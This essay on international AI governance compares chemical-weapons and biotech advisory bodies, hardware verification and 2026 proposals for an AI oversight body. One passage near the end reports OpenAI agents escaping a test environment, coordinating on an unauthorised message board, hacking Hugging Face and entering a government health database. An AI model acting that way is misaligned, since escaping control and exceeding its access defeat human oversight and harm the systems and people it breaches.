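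One such group, with 15 members from 14 countries, spent 2025 studying AI. The European Union and the United States helped fund its work, and China hosted one of its meetings, which is more cooperation than most AI bodies have managed. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the group published in March, found that AI was already helping chemists plan how to make compounds and predict their properties, and that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to develop a chemical weapon. Remotely operated automated laboratories could also change the signs that inspectors look for.

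The group made 16 recommendations. Half of them concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for instance to search members' declarations for inconsistencies or to train inspectors in simulated factories. Others ask the OPCW to keep monitoring the technology and to develop a list of warning signs of misuse. The group came closest to challenging developers when it suggested that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. It also suggested that the OPCW try to make these companies aware of the risks, but the companies would not have to answer.

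This restraint is deliberate. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and member states. Under the board's rules, members deliberate in closed sessions and need the Director-General's approval before they formally communicate with anyone outside the OPCW and its member states. Their mandate covers only science relevant to the treaty, so they could warn that a new method makes nerve agents easier to produce, but it isn't their job to ask why chemists study that method instead of safer pesticides.

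There are good reasons for the arrangement. The OPCW depends on chemical companies to declare their activities honestly, and they might be less helpful if its scientists criticised their research plans. Governments also seem to accept technical advice more readily when the decision is left to them. The board had rejected the idea that sedative-like chemicals could be "non-lethal" weapons, and in December 2021 OPCW members voted 85 to 10 that the treaty doesn't allow police to use such chemicals as aerosols. That decision restricted governments and their police forces but not what chemists could study.

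A question can change what scientists examine. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that is not part of the OPCW invited an American company that used AI to discover drugs to talk about how others might misuse its technology. The company's researchers had never seriously considered this. They checked whether it could be misused, were alarmed by the result and published a warning to their field. An advisory board allowed to write to companies directly could ask many more such questions.

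### Which bodies changed what scientists did

| Body | What gave it influence | What scientists did differently | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Conditions on NIH grants | Followed common safety rules across the United States | Lost its powers in stages; the rules remain |
| Cambridge Experimentation Review Board | A city council that could pass laws | Waited about seven months and added safeguards | Disbanded; a permanent city committee followed |
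| NSABB | Publicity, and the government's decision to act on some of its advice | Delayed two papers; later faced wider reviews | Nearly dormant |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Access to the Director-General and member states | Little that anyone can trace to the board | Still active |

Funding conditions had the widest effect. American biologists followed the gene-splicing guidelines because their laboratories depended on NIH funding, and flu researchers stopped some experiments in 2014 when their funding stopped. Most frontier AI developers don't depend on grants, so the same method would reach university researchers but miss the companies that matter most. The gene-splicing guidelines had a similar gap, as Genentech's work on insulin showed. Governments could attach conditions to something companies want, such as public contracts, but an international body would have to persuade governments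 to do it.

Law was the only one of these tools that reliably covered companies. The Cambridge residents had no legal power, but the council could turn their advice into law, which gave Harvard good reason to cooperate. An advisory body is much easier to ignore if no one can turn its advice into law.

The NSABB had no power to compel journals, but it used publicity to quickly get two of the world's leading journals to hold back papers. Within four months it had backed down on most of its advice. The dispute still pushed the government to write rules, so a challenge can matter even when the body that made it backs down.

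The effect of lay membership is harder to isolate. The Cambridge residents largely agreed with most scientists, so they hardly changed which experiments went ahead. They mainly added safeguards, extended the rules to companies and reached a decision that the city could accept. Outsiders on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee helped make gene therapy a matter for public discussion, but religious leaders and a presidential commission had raised it first.

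Three of these four bodies were American, and people remember them partly because their disputes were dramatic, so they are a poor sample of advisory boards. We can also learn more from them about stopping or slowing research than about starting it. It may be easier to persuade a company to put ten people on a neglected problem than to abandon a profitable one, but none of the four bodies had the job of getting neglected work started.

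## How far the comparison with weapons treaties holds, and whether states would agree

The National Institutes of Health could change what American biologists did because one government paid for much of their research. An international body for AI would need many governments to agree. The best evidence that they might is their existing bans on biological and chemical weapons. This evidence is strongest if AI resembles those weapons in five ways: inspectors have something definite to inspect; they can tell forbidden work from permitted work; those doing the work are governments or answer to them; most of those doing the work want the restraint; and the technology changes slowly enough for inspectors to keep up.

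### What inspectors could examine

A frontier AI project is much harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. A few test tubes can hold enough bacteria to start a weapons programme, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

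Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware methods for controlling AI by how close they were to use in April 2026. These are some that inspectors might want:

| What inspectors would examine | How they could do it | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Visit them, and look for undeclared ones with power records and infrared images | Usable now | Visits take a lot of labour and can't be continuous |
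| Where chips are | Time how long a chip takes to answer signals from known places | Needs engineering | Someone might build equipment to fake the answer |
| How much work chips do | Build a tamper-resistant counter into each chip | Needs research | Nobody has a working prototype |
| Training records | Have the developer save copies of a model during training, then repeat part of the training to see if the results match | Needs research | Nobody has shown that the procedure is both secure and efficient |
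| Models | Run an agreed test in a sealed part of the chip, which reveals only the result | Needs research | The sealed mode didn't yet work across many chips at once |

The timing method depends on the speed of light. If a chip responds to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

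Ansari lists six methods for checking a developer's claims, of which only on-site inspection is fully ready for use. The methods that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that count their own calculations, and the chips would take another four years to become common. If work had started in April 2026, that would happen between late 2031 and 2034. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless a group of governments keeps renewing their licence, but many countries would refuse to buy a chip that foreigners could switch off.

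Inspectors could do useful work with imperfect equipment. Ansari argues that the hardware should make tampering obvious rather than impossible, the standard nuclear inspectors use. A host government can easily break the seal inspectors put on a container of uranium, but the inspectors will notice.

Inspectors can also interview staff, which needs no new technology. The Soviet biological weapons programme became known because people who worked on it defected. Hundreds of employees may know what an AI company is training, and many later take jobs with its rivals, so inspectors might learn more from staff who are promised whistleblower protection than from a counter on a chip.

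A finished model is much harder to control than its training. Sarin leaves traces in soil for years, but someone can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives and carry it out of the building. If the developer has published the model file, there is nothing left to inspect. Inspection is therefore a reasonable way to police the training of frontier models, but not their use.

### Telling forbidden AI from permitted AI

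The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemicals by purpose, which works because almost no one has a peaceful reason to load sarin into a shell. Purpose is a much less useful test for AI, because the same model can help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Its developer may not know how well it does either until training is over.

Regulators have therefore used computing power as a rough measure of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, and gives the developer extra duties. Ansari describes four ways a developer can get around such a threshold: improve an existing model with a little more training, teach a small model to imitate a large one, enlarge a model after its first training, or spend the extra computing power when the model answers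 questions.

It is also hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that combines several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. If it monitored 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of them secret training runs, and was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Roughly five alarms in six would be false. Checking 60 jobs is still much easier than checking 1,000, but even a correct alarm shows only that someone is training AI, and most AI training would be legal.

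A body that challenges priorities avoids most of these problems because it never has to prove that anyone broke a rule. It can learn a good deal from published papers, job advertisements and grant lists, and it can ask developers for the rest, such as what share of their computing power went to safety research last year. A developer could answer without revealing anything about how its models work, and an outside accountant could check the figure.

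### Private companies and the pace of change

Private companies own most of the plants that chemical weapons inspectors visit, and they admit inspectors because national laws require it. The common objection that AI belongs to companies while weapons belong to governments therefore matters less than it sounds. There are several thousand of these plants, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Nearly all of those companies are in the United States and China, so the two governments could regulate almost all frontier AI if both wanted to.

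The bigger problem, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, is that AI companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. Regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or choose to show them. A chemical inspector who can take her own samples is much less dependent on the company she is inspecting. In 2023 Britain gave its new AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major labs spend in a week.

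AI also changes too fast for the methods of existing treaties. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to agree to list the Novichok nerve agents. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, the computing power used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months, or grown about tenfold every 20 months. Any limit based on computing power would need frequent revision by a body that could act without unanimity. Chip factories may also spread to more countries while engineers are still developing the counters and locks that a treaty would rely on.

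Speed matters less for a body that questions priorities. New models come out every few months, but the field can neglect a subject, such as the effect of chatbots on lonely people, for years. A body that published its objections once a year would still raise most of them in time.

### Why the chemical industry wanted a treaty

Chemical companies were early and useful supporters of the ban on chemical weapons. In 1989 their representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and backed a treaty. Companies then hosted trial inspections, which helped negotiators work out how inspectors could do their job without learning trade secrets.

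The ban cost these companies almost nothing, because they sold very few chemicals for weapons. Supporting it could also help repair their reputation. Western firms had supplied Iraq with ingredients for the gas it used in the 1980s, and a West German company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. Industry leaders also preferred to help write the rules if governments were going to regulate them anyway.

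They also had a financial reason, because the treaty's members agreed to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force.

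Industries don't always support inspections. American drug companies fought those proposed in the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), partly because inspectors might learn how they made a valuable product.

AI developers have some of the same motives as the chemical companies. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for governments to check what frontier models can do. Both men would benefit from rules that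 also bound their rivals, and both know that a disaster at one company could discredit the whole industry.

The important difference is that chemical companies gave up something they barely sold, while a limit on frontier AI would restrict AI companies' main product. Developers are therefore likely to support bans on uses that earn them nothing, such as making weapons, and shared standards they already nearly meet. They will probably be less keen on a body that asks why they haven't studied the heaviest users of their most popular product. As Xinhua reported them, neither Altman's nor Amodei's proposals would let an outsider object to what a company chooses to work on.

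Governments could try to recreate the financial motive. A group of countries with a large combined market could agree to buy AI services for their hospitals and schools only from companies that answer the body's objections. The condition would be mild, since a company would only have to reply, but the American government might still treat it as a trade barrier and retaliate.

### What governments said in late 2026

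Governments have become much more interested in AI, but they want very different things. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The United States is the firmest opponent of an international body. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

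That same week, however, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks had been launched (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The American government evidently objects to institutions, not to discussing AI risk with a rival. A two-sided channel has no staff who might criticise American companies and no members who could outvote the United States.

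China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater say, Xinhua reported. Fu also promoted an intergovernmental AI organisation that China has helped to found in Shanghai. But Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. China might well welcome a body that questioned American companies' priorities, but its attitude would be clearer once the body had also questioned those of a Chinese company.

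The European Union has the AI Act, and some members want to go further. France called the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua. Governments don't always live up to such speeches. Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for large general-purpose models, and they describe the EU as retreating from safety towards competitiveness.

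Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the AI executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Such standards would not by themselves create an oversight institution, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that at home the government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment.

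Russia's representative told the Security Council that each country should decide its own controls on AI and that any talks should be between governments and work by consensus. Other governments know from the Biological Weapons Convention that Russia could use a consensus rule to block agreement.

Developing countries hold different positions. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Security Council against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Wilkinson and colleagues find that many poorer countries care more about access to computing power and data than about writing rules. These governments may prefer a body that challenges the AI community's priorities to one that inspects data centres, because their main complaint is that the field neglects their citizens.

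An inspectorate that includes both the United States and China therefore looks out of reach for now. A small advisory body doesn't need either of them to join. For example, the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel over American objections. But American companies could ignore such a body with their government's approval, so its influence would depend on journalists, customers, employees and other governments taking its objections seriously.

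### The case for having no single body

The world may not need a central AI body. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose collection of institutions could deal with climate change better than one comprehensive treaty, because it could adapt more easily and make progress wherever interests matched. The Carnegie Endowment expects a similar arrangement for AI.

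National and specialised regulators already know their subjects. An aviation regulator understands aircraft better than a general AI agency would, and a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a diagnostic tool that doesn't work. A coalition of willing countries can also start without waiting for the rest. In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw this happening, with like-minded states, the two AI superpowers and the UN all acting at the same time, and suggested that the UN might eventually bring these efforts together.

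Having several institutions also protects against the failure of any one of them. The OPCW's money troubles are so serious because no other organisation does its job. If three AI bodies each had a 30% chance of missing a particular danger, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be less than 3%.

But the three bodies would tend to make the same mistakes, because they would read the same papers, recruit from the same laboratories and rely on the same developers for data. They could all easily miss a problem that nobody had studied, and each might assume that it was someone else's responsibility. For example, if a teenager spends hours a day with an AI companion, a medicines regulator may decide that the app isn't a medical device, a privacy regulator looks at how the company handles the teenager's data, and a safety institute tests whether the model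 can help to make a bioweapon. All three could do their jobs well without anyone asking why there is so little research on companions.

Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis. The insurance group AIG sold protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt through a unit based largely in London. American states supervised its insurance companies, and the federal agency responsible for the whole group specialised in savings banks. No regulator stopped AIG from taking on more risk than it could survive, and the American government had to rescue it. In 2010 Congress created a council of regulators whose duties include looking for gaps in oversight between agencies. But most of its voting members run those agencies and have little reason to draw attention to their own omissions.

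The danger of gaps is a reason to add a small independent body that looks for what these institutions miss, but not to replace them all with a single institution. Most people who favour overlapping institutions could accept such a body, though they might reasonably ask why an existing organisation can't do the job. The UN AI Panel is the obvious candidate, but governments would first have to change its mandate, which requires it to avoid recommendations.

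### Whether it will take a disaster

Many people in AI policy suspect that governments will agree on serious rules only after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. They examine three crises to see what makes such progress possible.

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for acting. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million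 people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million, yet governments created few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people already trust the relevant experts and a suitable institution exists. By these standards, an AI failure that froze banks in New York, Shanghai and Frankfurt on the same day would be the most likely to lead to agreement. An AI-assisted pandemic of disputed origin would be among the least likely, although it is one of the disasters safety researchers fear most.

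The study's three crises are better evidence that a crisis can help states agree than that agreement requires one, because they can't show what governments do in quieter times. Chernobyl supports the view that a crisis is needed, since governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the explosion. But no biological disaster preceded the Biological Weapons Convention. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves describe how American officials had a draft ready for years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators. No sudden disaster prompted that agreement either. Powerful countries probably do seldom accept binding limits on something they value until it has hurt them, but accepting a body that only asks questions would be a much smaller concession.

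In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from its testing environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. By the end of that month the Security Council had held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the United States and China had agreed on their incident channel, and companies had signed the White House accord, but no government had accepted a binding international rule. This is modest evidence, but it is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues would predict, because the damage was limited and everyone could blame one company.

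Their most useful advice is that governments should prepare before a crisis by drafting agreements now, in separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit whatever happens. Supporters of an AI body could likewise write its charter in advance, at very little cost. Poorer countries have a particular reason to take part early, because they had little influence over the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis but were still affected by them.

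A disaster would be a poor reason to found a body meant to challenge priorities, because everyone would concentrate on preventing another like it. Slower harms, such as AI that works badly in most African languages, may never cause a crisis. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the US government greatly increased its spending on research into germs that could serve as weapons. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health, complaining that the new priority was drawing effort away from germs that make far more people ill. The agency's leaders disputed the letter's figures and kept the programme.

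## Proposals for an AI body, compared by their powers

By late 2026 a law professor, a chief executive, the Chinese government, the UN Secretary-General and a team of researchers in Sweden and Britain had each proposed an international AI body. They used similar words, such as "independent" and "oversight", for very different things. The easiest way to compare the proposals is by what each body could do about a company that didn't want to cooperate.

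### Five powers

An overseer can have five powers. They form a rough ladder, because a company gives up more at each step.

| Power | What the overseer can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Put a question to the company | Ignore it |
| See | Read records, interview staff and test models | Hope the findings stay private |
| Publish | Tell the public what it found, without the company's permission | Wait for the attention to fade |
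| Require a reply | Make the company answer in public, by a deadline and with reasons | Give a poor reason and carry on |
| Stop | Halt a training run, a release or a running system | Appeal, or move the work abroad |

Real institutions don't always have these powers in order. The UN AI Panel can publish but has no right to see a company's records. Bank supervisors see almost everything and can stop many of a bank's activities, but they keep most of what they learn confidential. An English coroner can require a company to reply without ever having entered its offices.

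A body that challenged the AI community's priorities would mainly need the power to ask questions, publish and require replies. It would work better if it could also see some records, such as those showing how a company divides its computing power. It would have little use for the power to stop work, because it would be challenging companies over work they aren't doing. But companies might not take its questions seriously unless ignoring them could lead to stronger action.

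### Why banks answer their supervisors

A bank supervisor usually starts with a question. If the answer worries her, she sends a warning, and if the bank does nothing, she gives an order. She can then freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital, and as a last resort she can take away its licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that everyone knows the next step in advance. They draw on *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who argued that regulators should try persuasion first, and that persuasion works best when the regulator has tougher measures available.

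Suppose it would cost a bank 10 million francs to fix its weak controls, and a formal order to fix them would cost it 100 million in all, including lost business. A bank that cared only about money would ignore a supervisor's warning unless it put the chance of an order above 10%. For warnings to work, the bank has to believe that the supervisor might give the order, even if she may rarely have to.

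Credit Suisse failed even though its supervisor had broad powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action, but the scandals and losses continued. In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so fast that the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's sale to its rival, UBS, over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an overseer has to use the powers it has, since FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest.

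That is fair, but FINMA had good reason to hesitate. Closing a bank of that size could have set off the crisis FINMA was supposed to prevent, and the bank's managers presumably knew it. FINMA also had no power to fine the bank. After the collapse, it asked for that power and for rules that would hold named managers responsible. An AI overseer whose only serious threat was to shut down OpenAI would have the same problem. A smaller threat, such as delaying one release by 30 days, would be more credible to companies.

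Bank supervision also shows that an overseer can start without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think AI companies could begin the same way. But New York's banks had a stronger motive to cooperate, because a run on one of them could ruin the others within days, and expulsion cut a bank off from the system that settled its payments. An AI company would lose much less by leaving a voluntary scheme.

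One institution can oversee while another punishes. The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes common standards for banks, and national supervisors enforce them. Aviation works similarly. A country that departs from the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards has to notify the organization of the difference. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that this modest rule produced a habit of compliance because countries could see what their peers were doing. That probably helped, but so did the American aviation regulator, which stops airlines from opening new routes to the United States if their home country falls short of the standards.

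An AI body could therefore manage with weak powers if others, such as national regulators, large customers or investors, were prepared to act on its findings.

### Chesterman's agency in 2021 and 2026

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He wanted to copy the bargain behind nuclear inspections, in which countries without nuclear weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for agreeing not to build bombs. His agency would likewise help spread the benefits of AI while policing a few "red lines".

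The main red lines would cover weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control, and AI systems that people might be unable to control or contain. States would also have to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would collect information about rogue systems, and governments would notify it of emergencies that could cause harm across borders.

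Member states would run the agency. At the IAEA, a board of some members meets five times a year, appoints the head and judges whether countries are complying. Chesterman thinks this works better than leaving everything to a yearly meeting of all members. He acknowledges that such an agency would be small. When he wrote, the IAEA had a budget of about $700 million and 2,500 staff, making it less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department.

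Companies would obey their own governments, which would turn the red lines into national law. If a government refused to act, the agency could turn to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA has done over North Korea and Iran. This gives the agency a formal route to the power to stop, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could each veto any action against themselves.

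Chesterman returned to the idea five years later with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had served with him on a UN advisory body on AI. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) describes a much milder agency. It would maintain a shared base of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build their own regulators and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and the article proposes no red lines.

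Chesterman and Hall also changed how the agency would start. In 2021 Chesterman had complained that proposals to begin with something less formal lacked "normative teeth" and were not meant to include every country. In 2026 he and Hall wanted a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" to begin without waiting for a universal treaty. They named Britain, France, India, Singapore and the Gulf states among the countries that could build momentum. They thought the United States and China would eventually be indispensable but shouldn't be able to delay the start.

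This is a sensible trade, since an agency with modest powers can do more than a powerful one that is never founded. But Chesterman and Hall don't explain who would choose the agency's leaders or pay for it, which become urgent questions if companies help found it. They say only that companies must be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it".

The agency Chesterman and Hall propose might do little to challenge the AI community's priorities. They worry that a few people will capture the benefits of AI, and note that scientists can't settle political questions about who gets what. Yet the tasks they list for the agency are about evidence, standards and training. A place to exchange information about frontier risks could even strengthen the field's existing focus on those risks.

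### Proposals led by the United States, China and the UN

Chesterman and Hall were partly responding to Sam Altman, who had called in the Financial Times on 2 July 2026 for a "simple framework" to govern advanced AI. As they describe it, the United States would lead a forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They thought this would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that Altman hadn't mentioned the UN, even though he was writing the week before its first Global Dialogue on AI.

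A forum led by the United States would presumably rely on the American government to issue its invitations and provide much of its money. Companies would have more reason to take the forum's questions seriously than a letter from the UN, because only the American government could easily make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obey. But the forum would probably be slow to criticise American companies, and countries outside it would have no say in what it asked.

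China has gone further than anyone else in creating an actual organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, although Guterres attended the ceremony. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua, whose *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) records the lawmakers' approval.

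The agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership. But the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China. As founder and host, China will probably have the most influence over who runs it.

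The organisation would impose few obligations on companies or governments. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported that the organisation's priority will be to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and support the UN's development goals. Joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This makes the organisation a poor overseer, but it could still change what the field works on. If it paid for research on AI for Amharic or Bengali, it would address the neglect of those languages without having to persuade a company to do so. It would be much less likely to ask a Chinese company why it had neglected an area of research.

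Huang wants the organisation to be far stronger. In his design, members would first sign a general treaty and then add protocols with binding standards for high-risk uses of AI, and the organisation would monitor compliance. A council modelled on the International Labour Organization would give an equal voice to governments, developers and the communities that AI affects. Those communities could use the council to object when developers neglect a problem. But the organisation attracts governments partly by promising few constraints, so its members are unlikely to adopt his design soon.

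On 23 November 2026, at the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Meeting those requests would require someone to have the power to obtain this information and publish it. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that humanity keeps control of the technology. In Xinhua's account, Guterres did not specify who would appoint the overseers, who would pay them or what companies would have to do.

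The summit came closer to challenging priorities than Guterres did. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. This is a clear objection to where the money goes, but it is another appeal that nobody is required to respond to.

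### "Who Can Say No?"

The most detailed plan for a new body comes from *Who Can Say No?*, which Rosenbacke and colleagues published in October 2026. They think people are giving control away to AI, one decision at a time, because organisations leave nobody in a position to refuse. They want every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
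- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer must pass four tests. It must name a person with the authority to decide, because nobody can question a committee or a job title afterwards. It must give the date when the arrangement began or will begin. It must include a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers, though a company that has done neither can still pass by admitting it.

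A developer's statement that its safety board can pause any launch would fail all four tests. To pass, it would have to name the person who can pause a launch and state that she had held this power since, for example, 1 March. It would also have to include a record, for example that she had reviewed 14 launches, changed three and stopped none, and that nobody had yet tested the procedure. A long list of stops could mean that the reviewer is vigilant or that people were careless earlier in the process, so more stops would not necessarily be better.

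The tests show only whether anyone can check an answer, not whether the answer is good. A company could pass by stating that no outsider can stop it and that it has no plans to change that, as long as it included a name, a date and a number. The written statement would still be useful, because customers and legislators could respond to it.

For the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build every new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review with a predefined scope. If a company finished a model every two months and a team needed four months to review each one, after a year the company would have built six models and the team would have reviewed three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They concede that neither time proves a model safe, and that companies will try to manipulate both.

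A small body would judge the answers. Its draft terms are unusually specific:

| Feature | What Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Members | Five to seven, including one each from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, an industry that uses AI, and a field such as public health. No company or fund under judgement gets a seat |
| Terms | Three years. Only a majority of the other members can remove someone |
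| Money | A levy on participating AI companies and investors, which they pay into a common pool. No contributor may provide more than 20%, and the body needs two years of funding before its first judgement |
| Output | Every answer, with a reasoned judgement beside it and the organisation's unedited response, plus a list of those that haven't answered |
| Timing | First judgements within eight weeks of the deadline, then updates every six months |
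| End | The body dissolves if no company or fund has taken part after two years |

The body could ask questions and publish, but it couldn't require anyone to reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to Sweden's Council on Legislation, in which senior judges give a public opinion on whether a proposed law is sound. The judges can't stop the government, but a government that ignores them has to do so openly. The new body would be in a slightly weaker position, because the Swedish judges can read a bill whether or not ministers want to discuss it, whereas a company could send the new body nothing.

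Some of the terms are very good. The rule on removal would have protected José Bustani, whom governments voted out of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. But it would also let a majority expel a colleague for disagreeing too often. Organisations being judged would see the judgement before publication and could correct mistakes but not suppress it.

Capping each contributor at 20% of the funding protects the body from any single contributor, but five AI companies could provide all the money and leave together. A second cap, on the total share from AI companies, would fix this. Organisations could also use the sunset clause to help close the body by refusing to take part, but they would all have to refuse, and a single pension fund could keep it open. The terms don't state who would choose the first members, which may matter more than anything else in the table.

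Rosenbacke and colleagues don't expect all this at once. At first they ask only that companies publish their answers, which a company could do next week without anyone's agreement. The body would come next, together with contracts that let outsiders stop a company's work, and laws would follow. To support this order, they list fifty older arrangements, from referees to bank audits, and argue that almost all of them began as one simple rule. They acknowledge that the list is only illustrative. It can't show that starting small usually works, because it leaves out the simple rules that never developed further.

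Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. If companies had to record who made each decision and who challenged it, demand for such tools would grow. This interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Their body would mostly judge whether people can stop dangerous work. The two published times would reveal something about priorities by showing whether a company's checking was keeping up with its building. But none of the three questions would uncover a subject that a company had never studied.

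### Evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is the only one here that frontier developers have promised to carry out. It could do part of an international body's work, and much sooner.

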